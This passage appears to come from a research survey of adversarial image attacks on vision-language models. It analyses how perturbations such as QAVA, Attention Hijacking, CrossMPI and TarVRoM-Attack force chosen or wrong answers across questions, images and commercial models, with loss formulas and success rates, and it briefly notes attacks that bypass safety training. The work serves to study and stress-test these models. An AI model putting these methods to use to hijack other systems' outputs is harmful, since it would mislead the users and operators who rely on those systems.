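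CIA combines the two approaches by changing the context and also using a loss on the answer. This may explain why it can force words that no object represents, such as "no" (93.5%) and "sorry" (68.4%). But all its main targets are single words, so the results do not show whether it could force a whole sentence.

Encoder attacks also tend to lose detail. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the target was a painting of two mice in a study, but MiniGPT-4 described two raccoons at a table with a book and a pen. M-Attack showed the same tendency in a test with 1,000 image pairs, where 86.8% of GPT-4o's descriptions passed a similarity threshold of 0.3 but only 5.6% passed 0.9. An approximate description may be enough for an attacker who wants the model to report a different kind of scene, but not for one who wants it to output a web address, since one wrong character can make the address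 useless.

The two goals also need different tests. Exact match suits a forced sentence but would reject almost every correct answer in the concept column. Searching for the word "cat" would accept only the first of the four answers, although all four fit the target picture. A better test would be to ask the model the same varied questions about the perturbed photograph and the target picture, then check whether the answers agree. It would also need to exclude questions that have the same answer for the original photograph and the target picture, because the answers to those would agree even if the attack failed.

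### QAVA: spoiling the answer to any question

QAVA, the query-agnostic visual attack by Zhang and colleagues, also alters the image's representation, but it is untargeted and meant only to make a model answer incorrectly when the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance.

The attack works on the Q-Former, the connecting module in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes the question as input along with the encoder's output, so the image tokens can change with the question, unlike in the standard design.

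QAVA draws questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQA v2 validation set, without checking whether they suit the image. For each question, it computes the Q-Former's output for the clean and the perturbed image. It then optimises the pixels, without using the language model, to increase the mean squared difference between the two outputs, summed over all the sampled questions.

#### How close it comes to knowing the questions

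Zhang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP on 32 images with 50 questions each. They compared QAVA's loss with the ordinary loss on the model's answer, using PGD and a budget of 8/255 for both. The table gives the VQA score, which measures agreement with ten human answers per question, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Clean images scored 78.0.

| Questions used in the attack | Ordinary loss | QAVA's loss |
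|---|---|---|
| The 50 test questions | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 10 random questions | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |

With ten random questions, QAVA lowers the score by 33.2 points. The ordinary attack lowers it by 35.6 points when given all 50 test questions, so QAVA achieves 93% of that reduction without using any of them. QAVA also takes 387 seconds instead of 7,788 and needs about a fifth of the memory.

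The results were similar on VizWiz, a set of 8,000 images with one question each. The ordinary attack, when given the question, lowered the score from 33.1 to 10.5, and QAVA lowered it to 10.7.

Using more questions improves attacks that use the ordinary loss but makes almost no difference to those that use QAVA's. Questions written for the particular image also brought little benefit. Zhang and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why unrelated questions work. One possibility is that the question mainly affects which features the Q-Former selects from the encoder's output. If the perturbation has damaged most of that output, any selection will contain errors.

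QAVA's loss with ten random questions beat the ordinary loss with 25 on six of the eight versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP tested. It did worse on the other two, both versions of BLIP-2.

#### From spoiled answers to chosen ones

The damage also extends from question answering to captioning. InstructBLIP's score on CIDEr, a standard measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 160.5 to 16.9. The ordinary loss with random questions reduced it only to 71.4.

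This is better evidence of transfer between questions and tasks than the papers on M-Attack and PRAF-Attack provide, but it is for untargeted attacks, which are easier. The VQA score doesn't measure whether the wrong answers fit a single alternative image. For example, if a model answers "red", "seven" and "a bus" to three questions about a picture of a dog, all three count as wrong even though they are unrelated.

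## Making the model attend to the image instead of the question

Attention Hijacking, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to make the model output a fixed sentence by weakening the question's effect on the answer. It adds a loss term that shifts the language model's attention from the question to the perturbed image. On InternVL-2.5, the attack produced the exact target for 95.7% of irrelevant questions, compared with 3.5% for PGD. Most of this advantage disappears without the attention term, but why the term works is less certain.

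### Attention weights

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. When a head processes a token, it assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each token also has a value vector, which holds the information the token can pass on. The head multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results.

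A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Suppose the model is about to write the first word of its answer to "What breed is the dog?" One attention head might give a weight of 0.5 to the token "breed", 0.3 to an image token that covers the dog's ears, and 0.2 to the other tokens combined. "Breed" has the largest weight, but it adds little to the head's weighted sum if its value vector is close to zero.

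Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. As Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) explain in *What's in the Image?*, image tokens usually come before the question, so the question cannot alter them in any layer. A new question changes only which image information reaches the later tokens.

### What happens when an attack transfers

Wang and colleagues recorded the attention weights in InternVL-2.5 while PGD optimised an image. For the first eight answer tokens, they compared the weights on image tokens with those on question tokens. Question tokens kept the higher weights in most heads throughout the run, but image tokens gradually overtook them in a few heads in the intermediate layers.

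They then paired the finished image with new questions. Those heads continued to attend mainly to the image when the model still gave the target answer, but not when it gave a normal answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on preserving this attention pattern, but they supported this with a few examples and did not count how often it holds across the test set.

The broken pattern could also be a result of the failure instead of its cause. When the attack fails, the model answers normally and writes different words, and a head may attend to different tokens when the next word is "child's" than when it is "Sorry". Researchers could remove this difference by supplying the target's words after a question on which the attack failed and measuring attention at those words. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

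### The attention loss

For each selected head and each target token, the attack computes the average weight on an image token, Ā_img, and the average weight on a question token, Ā_txt. The new term penalises heads in which the first is less than r times the second:

L_AR = Σ max(0, r − Ā_img / (Ā_txt + τ))²

The sum runs over the selected heads and all the target's tokens. The threshold r is 1.5, and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.0, and a ratio of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.09. Ratios of 1.5 or more incur no penalty, so the optimisation stops pushing heads that have reached the threshold.

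The attack minimises the usual loss on the target answer plus λ × L_AR, with λ set to 1. It selects 40% of the attention heads at random, using the same head positions in every layer and keeping them for the whole run. The rest of the method is the momentum attack with three questions and a decreasing step size. The attacker changes only the pixels, so when someone later uses the image, the image itself has to shift the model's attention.

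#### What a ratio of 1.5 means

The ratio compares averages per token, so it hides how much attention the image receives in total. Take a picture with 256 image tokens, a question with 20 tokens, and a head that divides all its attention between them. If each question token has an average weight of a, each image token needs 1.5a:

20a + 256 × 1.5a = 404a = 1

The question's share is 20/404, or 5%, and the image's share is 95%. The table shows how the penalty changes with these shares.

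| Image's share | Question's share | Ratio of averages | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.08 | 2.02 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 92.8% | 7.2% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.50 | 0 |

A head that splits its attention equally between image and question is therefore far from the threshold. The length of the question also matters, since a 100-token question could receive 21% of the attention without any penalty. These percentages are shares of only the attention that goes to the image and the question, while real heads also attend to earlier words of the answer and to other text.

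Models normally attend much more to each text token than to each image token. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) divided the average attention per text token by the average per image token while models answered questions about images. This ratio was 2.26 in the first two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33.10 in the last two. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 1.91 and 15.63. The attack uses the inverse ratio, image to text, which is 0.03 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.06 for LLaVA-1.5 in the last two layers. Reaching 1.5 in those layers would require roughly a 50-fold increase for Qwen2.5-VL and a 23-fold increase for LLaVA-1.5, though individual heads differ from these averages.

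### Why less attention to the question should help

The theoretical argument builds on the margin, the target token's lead over its closest rival. The inequality given earlier limits the change in the margin by how much the question's contribution to the model's internal state changes. That contribution is a weighted sum of the question tokens' value vectors. If these vectors cannot exceed a certain length, a small total weight keeps the sum small. Wang and colleagues therefore write

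|Δ(q′) − Δ(q)| ≤ C × (total attention on the question)

where C is a constant. Suppose the margin is 2 and C is 10. If 5% of the attention goes to the question, a new question can change the margin by at most 0.5, and the target token still wins. If 60% goes to the question, the margin could change by 6, which is enough to lose the token.

The image's contribution has to favour the target as well. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, because the usual loss adjusts the image until the target becomes likely. Putting the two parts together gives a lower limit on the margin with a new question:

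Δ(q′) ≥ α × (image attention) − γ × (question attention) − β

Here α describes how strongly the image favours the target, γ how strongly the question can interfere, and β everything else. With invented values of α = 4, γ = 8 and β = 1, a head that gives 95% of its attention to the image and 5% to the question has a lower limit of 3.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.4. If the head gives 40% to the image and 60% to the question, the limit is −4.2. When the limit is negative, the inequality no longer guarantees success, though the attack may still succeed.

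The argument leaves several gaps:

- **Linearity.** It treats the margin as changing in proportion to small changes in the internal state. An unrelated question may cause too large a change for this to hold.
- **Unmeasured constants.** Wang and colleagues do not estimate C, α, β or γ, so the inequalities cannot predict a success rate or the best value of r.
- **Attention to the new question.** The question's contribution can change because of the attention on either question, but the attack controls attention only for the questions used in optimisation. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the low attention carries over, but their formula does not imply that it must.
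- **Mixed information.** The formula treats the image and the question as separate contributions. In a model with many layers, question tokens have already absorbed information from the image, and earlier answer tokens have absorbed information from the question.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument shows only that low attention to the question can be enough for transfer. An attack could also transfer when the model attends strongly to the question, if the perturbed image changed the question tokens' vectors in the same way whatever the user asked.

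### Results on four models

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for Attention Hijacking on exact, similar and irrelevant questions. The comparison columns show the highest rate any of the three standard attacks reached on irrelevant questions. All figures are percentages and count only exact matches.

| Model | VLGuard | Best standard attack, irrelevant | VQAv2 | Best standard attack, irrelevant |
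|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 97.8 / 97.1 / 95.7 | 3.5 | 96.8 / 96.0 / 87.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0 / 79.0 / 66.2 | 2.6 | 92.0 / 86.8 / 72.6 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0 / 86.0 / 67.4 | 23.8 | 93.0 / 81.0 / 59.0 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.0 / 89.0 / 64.5 | 29.6 | 98.8 / 93.0 / 68.4 | 25.0 |

On irrelevant questions, the lowest rate for Attention Hijacking, 59.0%, is about twice the highest for any standard attack. The gain on reworded questions can be much smaller. On DeepSeek-VL with VLGuard, PGD reaches 83.1%, and Attention Hijacking adds only six points.

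The attack still succeeds less often as the question becomes less similar. On every model except InternVL-2.5, between 27% and 41% of irrelevant questions did not produce the target. Wang and colleagues ran their ablations, which remove or change one part of the method, on InternVL-2.5, so those results may not carry over to models on which the attack works less well. No other group appears to have published a replication.

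The attention term also helps when the attacker has no target sentence. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues made the model less likely to produce the token that ends an answer. With half the usual perturbation budget, answers to new questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens, far longer than with the standard attacks. Wang and colleagues also report better transfer for attacks that bypass safety training.

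### What the attention term contributes

The main comparison gives Attention Hijacking other advantages besides its attention term, since the standard attacks used one question and lacked the decreasing step size. Two of the later experiments help to separate these effects. Each used InternVL-2.5, three questions and the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it". Combining their results gives the following rates for exact, similar and irrelevant questions:

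| | Fixed step size | Decreasing step size |
|---|---|---|
| Without the attention term | 91.0 / 24.0 / 14.2% | 100 / 90.7 / 14.0% |
| With the attention term | 90.0 / 86.7 / 74.7% | 100 / 99.6 / 99.6% |

For reworded questions, either the attention term or a decreasing step size gives most of the improvement by itself. For irrelevant questions, a decreasing step size makes no difference by itself, while the attention term adds 60 points with a fixed step size and 86 with a decreasing one. A decreasing step size seems to help the attack settle on a solution, but without the attention term that solution still depends on the subject of the question.

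This comparison assumes that the two experiments shared all their other settings. That is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues' baseline figures conflict for both rewordings and irrelevant questions. In one table, the momentum attack scores 12.7% on irrelevant questions with the refusal target. The average over the five targets would then be at least 2.5%, but it is 0.9% in the main results, so the two figures cannot describe the same set-up. No version of a standard attack exceeds 14.2% on irrelevant questions with this target, so the attention term's advantage there holds whichever table is right. The large effect of step size on rewordings is less certain.

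The earlier test of one to six questions showed that extra questions make little difference once the attack includes the attention term. With one question, the attack is nearly as fast as PGD and uses only 4% more memory, because the model computes attention weights anyway. Using three questions raises the extra memory to 42% and makes each step much slower. An attacker with many images would probably prefer the single-question version.

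#### The weight and the threshold

The attack works over a wide range of values for λ, the weight of the attention term. Its success rate on irrelevant questions is 23.4% with λ at 0.001, 88.8% at 0.01, 99.6% at 1 and 97.0% at 10. A weight as low as 0.01 may be enough because the term sums so many penalties. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 40% of the heads is about 410. With eight target tokens, that makes roughly 3,300 penalties of up to 2.25 each.

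Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold r from 0.01 to 10. Success peaked at around 1.5 and declined at higher values. In the example with 256 image tokens, a threshold of 10 would require more than 99% of the attention to go to the image. The researchers suggest that such a strict requirement interferes with lowering the loss on the answer.

#### Which layers and heads

Applying the term to all layers gave the best transfer. When Wang and colleagues applied it to one layer at a time, success on the exact question stayed high whichever layer they chose, but transfer was generally better with early and middle layers than with late ones. They argue that an early change in attention affects all the layers after it.

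Studies of ordinary images also suggest that late layers have less influence over how a model uses the image. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention to image tokens in every layer after 40 of InternVL2-76B, the objects the model described barely changed. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much information about the answer the image tokens and question tokens held in LLaVA models. The share held only in the image tokens peaked early and fell to about 6% in the final layer, while the share held only in the question tokens rose to about 82%. By then, most of what the model uses from the image has already moved out of the image tokens.

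The choice of heads matters less than the choice of layers, although using too few heads makes the attack less reliable. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They disabled heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it named the main object in a picture. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score. If many heads carry the same information, a random 40% should include enough of them.

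Their work may also help explain why standard attacks often still work after the user rewords the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B relied on nearly the same heads for ten different wordings of the request to name the object. An attack that happens to affect those heads could keep working until the user asks for something that involves other heads.

### Does low attention to the question explain transfer?

Wang and colleagues compared their attention term with three alternatives. The last row of the table comes from their test without any attention term.

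| Attention term | Exact | Similar | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 1.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Ratio as high as possible, no threshold | 97.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Averages at least 0.02 apart | 100% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| All attention on the image, spread evenly | 100% | 70.6% | 20.0% |
| None | 100% | 90.7% | 14.0% |

Moving attention off the question is not enough in practice to make an attack transfer, even if it would be under the simplified theory. If it were enough, the alternative that aims for zero attention on the question should transfer best. But that alternative reaches only 20.0% on irrelevant questions, and on reworded questions it does worse than using no attention term.

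But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of low attention to the question, because this alternative also requires equal attention to every image token. With 256 image tokens, a head that gives 5% of its attention to the question and spreads the rest evenly over the image has a loss of only 0.05. If it gives half its attention to the question instead, the loss is 0.69. A head that ignores the question but gives half its attention to one image token has nearly the same loss, 0.67. The attack may need to concentrate attention on the patches that carry the target's information, which this term discourages.

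No head can satisfy the term that requires averages at least 0.02 apart if a picture has 256 tokens, because the average weight per image token cannot exceed 1/256, or about 0.004. The term's penalties are also tiny. A head that splits its attention equally between the image and a 20-token question incurs a penalty of 0.002, compared with 2.02 under the ratio rule. Wang and colleagues do not mention adjusting λ for each alternative, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how strongly each term acted.

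#### The question as a route for the image

Attention to the question can also help the image influence the answer. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 pictures while they blocked attention between different groups of tokens. They scored how well the objects in each description matched those in the original description, from 0 to 1. Descriptions scored around 0.8 even when blocking had hardly any effect.

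When the answer tokens could not attend to the image, the score was still 0.4, because the question tokens held a compressed version of the image. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, the score fell to zero. A loss that removes attention to the question would therefore also block one of the ways a perturbed image can affect the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much information takes this route. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA models first transfer general features of the image to the question tokens, then add details of relevant objects, and finally pass the result to the position where the answer begins. Kim and colleagues found that image information went directly to the tokens of "ASSISTANT:", the marker that follows the question, and that almost none reached the question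 tokens.

Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5 and short answers, so neither the model nor the length of the answer explains the disagreement. But Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used questions that mentioned particular objects, such as what a door was made of, while Kim and colleagues always asked for the main object. The two groups also blocked attention in different ways. If the route depends on the question, an attack that relies on one route could fail when the question changes.

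#### Attention and influence

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the image controls the answer. Kim and colleagues studied ten models, including InternVL2.5-8B, and found that how much attention a head gave to the image did not reliably indicate how important the head was. Attention weights were more informative about individual image tokens, but many tokens with high weights were unnecessary for the answer.

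Some of these tokens may be attention sinks, which attract high weights whatever the text says. *See What You Are Told* (2025) traces visual sinks to unusually large values in a few dimensions of their vectors. The token that marks the start of the text has large values in the same dimensions. A perturbation could satisfy the attention loss by creating or strengthening sinks. That would reduce the question's influence, but the image tokens might pass on little information of their own.

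Wu, Tang and colleagues found that attention to the image can be lowest on the questions where the image matters most. They sorted questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text over the image. Removing the image reduced accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions where attention favoured text most, but raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth where attention favoured text least.

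These studies used ordinary images, so they don't contradict the finding that the attention term improves transfer. But they raise the possibility that it works partly for other reasons, such as making the optimisation change the model's internal state in many layers at once. A more direct test, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would take an ordinary PGD image that fails on an irrelevant question and reduce the attention to that question inside the model. If the model then gave the target answer, low attention to the question would be a cause of transfer.

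The attack was also tested in reverse, with text optimised to force the target across different images. In this version, the attention term favours text over the image. The attack reached 98.0% on unrelated images, but PGD without the term already reached 91.0%. Adversarial text may need less help because models already attend strongly to text. Another possible reason is that the attacker could set the text's vectors freely, whereas an image attack has to stay within a small perturbation budget.

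### Other explanations for failed transfer

*Fit the Distribution* attributes poor transfer to overfitting: the perturbation is too closely fitted to a particular image and question, or to a fixed training set. This is compatible with the attention account, because the perturbation could overfit by relying on a few heads that respond to one question. Overfitting is also consistent with VMA's results, which were better than PGD's on most exact questions but worse on irrelevant ones.

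In *Say What I Want! Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision Language Models*, Fu, Liu and colleagues blame unstable gradients. When an attack optimises against questions with very different meanings, each question can push the pixels in a different direction. This could explain why Attention Hijacking became less successful with more than three questions, but not why standard attacks transfer so badly, since they use only one question and so have no conflict between questions.

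The perturbed image could also change how the model interprets the question. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) builds an attack called CrossMPI on this idea. The attacker chooses a different image and question, and the attack makes the language model's hidden states (its internal vectors) resemble those for the chosen pair. In black-box tests, models carried out the attacker's task 66% of the time, 49 percentage points more than the average for four other attacks.

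CrossMPI works best when it targets the middle layers. To choose among them, Yang, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's hidden state to name the animal in a picture, then varied the prompt. They selected layers whose hidden state changed little when the prompt was reworded but clearly when the task changed. In a version of MiniGPT-4, these were layers 13 to 15. This result and Wang and colleagues' layer tests both suggest that the last layers are not the best target.

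CrossMPI's success rate is weak evidence of transfer to new questions, because the attacker knows the user's question in advance. But the two attacks should change the model's hidden states differently. If the model disregards the question, its hidden states should become similar for all questions about the perturbed image. If it reinterprets the question, its hidden states should resemble those for the attacker's question. Comparing hidden states across many questions could distinguish the two.

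*LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations for models that receive several images at once. One of its loss terms pushes the language model's attention weights away from their pattern on clean images, without specifically directing attention to the images. Another pushes the hidden states away from their clean values. Applying the first term to a targeted attack on one image would help to show whether transfer requires attention to the image or only a large change from the usual attention pattern.

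## Using one perturbation on many images

A perturbation optimised on one photograph almost never forces the chosen answer when added to another. Optimising on 20 photographs makes it work on new ones much more often, at least when the attacker wants the model to describe a different scene. Making the model output a fixed text for any image is harder, and published results are poor.

Luo and colleagues tested CroPA's perturbations on new questions and new images at the same time, and all the success rates were near zero. On the original images, CroPA had made OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to 74% of new questions, so nearly all of the loss must come from changing the image. CroPA makes the questions harder during optimisation but always uses the same image. Luo and colleagues suggested computing the perturbation over more images but left this to later work.

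A universal perturbation would also save a lot of time. CroPA takes about seven minutes per photograph, so protecting 1,000 private pictures with it would take nearly five days on one graphics processor. The owner would need to compute a universal perturbation only once and could then add it to each picture almost instantly.

### Why the original photograph matters

The loss depends on the sum of the photograph and the perturbation, so the optimisation can use anything in the photograph that helps. *Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a cat as the target. The perturbation was optimised on a single photograph and relied on its shadows to suggest the cat, and it failed when added to another picture.

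A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit in the vision encoder helps to detect ears and responds only when the contrast at some spot exceeds 10. In the first image, a shadow already gives that spot a contrast of 9. The perturbation adds 4, which raises the contrast to 13, so the unit responds. In the second image, the same spot is clear sky with a contrast of 2. The perturbation raises it only to 6, so the unit does not respond. A perturbation that works on both images has to add more than 8 at this spot, but an attack that uses only the first image needs to add just over 1.

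More generally, for a small perturbation the encoder's output is approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

where J(x) describes how the output reacts to small pixel changes around the picture x. Both terms change with the picture. The perturbation has to cover a different distance to the target from each starting point, and the same pixel changes push the output in a different direction. A universal perturbation needs an effect that stays roughly the same across pictures and is strong enough to outweigh whatever they show.

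Clipping is a smaller problem. Where the new photograph is almost white or almost black, colour values cannot move by the full 16, so part of the perturbation is lost.

### A shared perturbation for CroPA

In 2025, Mittal and colleagues followed Luo and colleagues' suggestion with a version of CroPA that trains a single perturbation for a set of photographs. For each photograph in turn, it picks a question at random, computes the loss on the target text and updates the shared perturbation. The questions still have their own perturbations, which make the target text harder to produce.

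They also tried two ways of varying the photographs during optimisation:

- **SCMix** takes two random crops of a photograph, enlarges them and averages them. It then blends the result with a second photograph, in proportions of 70% to 30%.
- **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from a second photograph over part of the first.

In both cases, the attack adds the perturbation after the mixing, so the perturbation stays intact while the underlying picture changes. The table shows how often the model failed to give the correct answer for new photographs.

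| Request | Shared perturbation | With CutMix | With SCMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 35.0% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Specific questions | 49.2% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| Classification | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Captioning | 50.0% | 55.0% | 95.0% |
| Overall | 43.6% | 55.7% | 70.6% |

These are untargeted rates, although the attack optimises for a chosen text, because models combine images and text in different ways. According to Mittal and colleagues, the image's influence fades as the answer gets longer in OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, whereas BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP merge image and text earlier, which makes it easier to force a chosen text on them.

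That is a reason not to compare targeted rates across models, but this table compares three versions of one attack, so targeted rates would have been informative.

The untargeted gains are also uncertain. The comparison has no clean photographs, so the model may make some of the errors even without an attack. Mittal and colleagues report the best result from each run, and for SCMix they also chose the best of several blending proportions, an advantage the plain version did not have. The overall rate is a simple average of the four tasks, so captioning supplies 11 of SCMix's 27 points. The classification and captioning rates are all multiples of five points, which suggests that they come from few tests.

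The explanation for the gains is also uncertain. Mittal and colleagues argue in one passage that CutMix does better because it keeps regions of the picture separate, and in another that SCMix does better because it varies position and scale. In the table, SCMix does better.

They conclude that there is a trade-off between transfer across questions and transfer across images, because CroPA ties the perturbation to one image. But any attack optimised on one image does that, and Luo and colleagues reported that CroPA still did better than the simpler methods when they combined new questions with new images or models. To demonstrate a trade-off, researchers would have to optimise on the same set of images, once with one question and once with many, and find that the extra questions lower success on new images.

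### The universal targeted objective

Lu and colleagues study attacks on closed commercial models, in which the attacker chooses a target picture and wants the model to describe it whatever photograph the user uploads. They write the goal as an average over photographs x and unknown models f:

min over δ of the average of D(f(x + δ), f(x_target))

D measures how much the model's answer for the perturbed photograph differs from its answer for the target picture. Each target has one perturbation, which must stay within the usual budget of 16/255.

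The attacker can't compute this average, because it covers every possible photograph and models whose gradients are secret. The attack replaces it with a sum over a few photographs and a few public vision encoders:

min over δ of Σⱼ Σᵢ lossᵢ(xⱼ + δ, x_target)

where j runs over the photographs and i over the encoders. The loss compares the encoders' vectors instead of written answers. The attacker then has to hope that the result carries over to new photographs and new models at once.

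This has the same form as Multi-P, with photographs in place of questions. Lu and colleagues say that applying an existing attack to the sum is possible but unstable. Attacks such as M-Attack compare a random crop of the photograph with a random crop of the target. With many photographs, each step also picks a photograph at random, so successive steps can pull the perturbation in very different directions.

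### How TarVRoM-Attack works

Lu and colleagues' method, TarVRoM-Attack, makes three changes. (They called it MCRMO-Attack in the February 2026 version of the paper.)

#### Several views of the target

A single random crop of the target image may show only background. TarVRoM-Attack uses four random crops, plus a fifth centred on the spot that receives the most attention in the surrogate encoder's last layer. For a picture of a cat in a garden, the fifth crop would probably contain the cat.

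Averaging the gradients from m random crops leaves their expected direction unchanged and divides their variance by m. With four crops, the typical random error is therefore half as large as with one. The fifth crop is chosen to give more weight to one part of the target, so this calculation doesn't cover it.

The printed algorithm updates the perturbation after every pairing of a photograph with a crop, rather than averaging the gradients. With 20 photographs and five crops, that makes 100 small updates per round. Many small updates can have a smoothing effect similar to averaging, but adding crops also adds updates, so an improvement could come from either the extra crops or the extra updates.

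#### Weighting the patches

The second change concerns which parts of the photograph have to match the target. The encoder gives one vector per patch. TarVRoM-Attack sorts the target's patch vectors into groups and represents each group by its average. For each patch of the photograph, it finds the highest cosine similarity r to any of these averages and turns it into a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/0.2))

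A patch with a similarity of 0.4 has a weight of 0.88, one with 0 has 0.5 and one with −0.2 has 0.27. The attack then tries to increase, for each patch, roughly

w × (match with the target) + 0.05 × (1 − w) × (similarity to the patch's original vector)

Patches that already resemble some part of the target therefore move towards it most strongly. The others are also pulled towards their original state, but only weakly because of the factor of 0.05. Lu and colleagues argue that a universal perturbation cannot use the details of any one photograph, so forcing every patch to match would produce accidental pairings and noisy gradients. The weighting is mild, since even a patch with no similarity to the target keeps half its weight.

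#### A learned starting point

With only 20 photographs, the result depends on where the optimisation starts. TarVRoM-Attack learns a starting perturbation by practising on many targets:

1. Start from a perturbation of zero.
2. Choose 16 target pictures and run five rounds of the attack on each, always from the current starting point.
3. Average the 16 resulting perturbations and move the starting point towards that average.
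4. Repeat this 125 times.

The attack on a particular target then begins from the learned starting point and runs for 300 rounds. Lu and colleagues believe that the starting point captures structure useful for many targets. It may suppress the original photograph's content, which would help regardless of what the target shows.

Learning the starting point takes 10,000 rounds in total, about as many as 33 full attacks of 300 rounds each. With GPT-4o, 50 rounds from the learned starting point give a success rate of 54.7% on new photographs, compared with 52.0% after 300 rounds from zero. An attacker who stops after 50 rounds saves 250 rounds per target, so the savings equal the initial 10,000 rounds after 40 targets.

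The algorithm as printed draws its practice targets from the same pool that it later attacks. If the experiments did this too, the starting point had already benefited from the test targets and might help less with a target outside that pool.

### Results on seen and unseen photographs

Lu and colleagues used 100 target pictures from MS-COCO. For each target, they optimised a perturbation on 20 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and tested it on 30 others from the same collection. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each described the target and the perturbed photographs. A judge compared the descriptions, and a similarity above 0.3 counted as a success.

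All figures in the table are percentages, and "seen" photographs are those used in the optimisation. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, a later method that also matches groups of patch vectors, make a separate perturbation for each photograph. The unseen columns show how well that perturbation works on a different photograph.

| Attack | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini, seen | Gemini, unseen | Claude, seen | Claude, unseen |
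|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 91.2 | 3.4 | 80.3 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| FOA-Attack | 93.0 | 3.3 | 85.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 2.6 |
| AnyAttack | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| UnivIntruder | 15.0 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Plain universal | 66.7 | 38.0 | 61.3 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 56.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o falls from 91.2% to 3.4% when a perturbation made for one photograph is applied to another. Even the 3.4% may not be due to the attack, because unrelated photographs sometimes have similar descriptions. The comparison didn't include unperturbed photographs, so it's unclear how often that similarity alone would pass the threshold for success.

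The plain universal attack applies FOA-Attack's method to the sum over 20 photographs, so comparing the two gives a fairly clean measure of what the extra photographs contribute. With GPT-4o, they add about 35 points on unseen photographs, and TarVRoM-Attack's other techniques add another 24.

AnyAttack has almost the same rate on seen and unseen photographs, as expected from a ready-made network that derives its noise from the target. Liu and Lao also used this network in *VisInject*. Its low rates here fit their suspicion that converting an image into noise loses much of its content, although they used different models and targets. UnivIntruder aims at a text instead of a picture, which puts it at a disadvantage when success means matching the description of a particular picture.

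#### How close the descriptions are

Many of the descriptions counted in the 61.7% success rate may fit the target only loosely. The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, so the successful answers averaged at most about 0.44, the figure if every failed answer had scored zero. The same calculation gives at most 0.58 for M-Attack on seen photographs. In the judge's instructions quoted earlier from another paper, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the same general theme with different descriptions.

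The keyword rates are consistent with this. Under TarVRoM-Attack, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's three keywords in 52.0% of cases, at least two in 34.5%, and all three in 9.9%. If the target is a child eating cake, the model may often mention a child or some food but will seldom describe the whole scene.

#### The low rates on Claude

On Claude, TarVRoM-Attack does better than M-Attack and FOA-Attack even on seen photographs, where those two attacks can fit each picture separately. The plain universal attack also optimises over many photographs but reaches only 13.8%, so that cannot be the whole reason. The patch weighting seems more important, since adding it to the plain attack raised the rate on seen photographs to 26.5%. It might therefore also improve attacks on single photographs.

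All three models in Lu and colleagues' main comparison are several generations old, so its rates are a poor guide to current models, which could be more or less vulnerable.

#### What each technique adds

Lu and colleagues also added the techniques one after another. The table gives success rates on unseen photographs.

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain universal | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
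| With several random crops of the target | 46.7% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| With the attention-based crop as well | 51.0% | 48.0% | 11.7% |
| With patch weighting as well | 52.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| With the learned starting point as well | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

The crops and the learned starting point provide most of the gain. Patch weighting raises GPT-4o's rate by eight points when used alone, but by only one point when added after the crops. Patch weighting and the crops may solve the same problem, since both reduce the influence of chance pairings between photograph and target.

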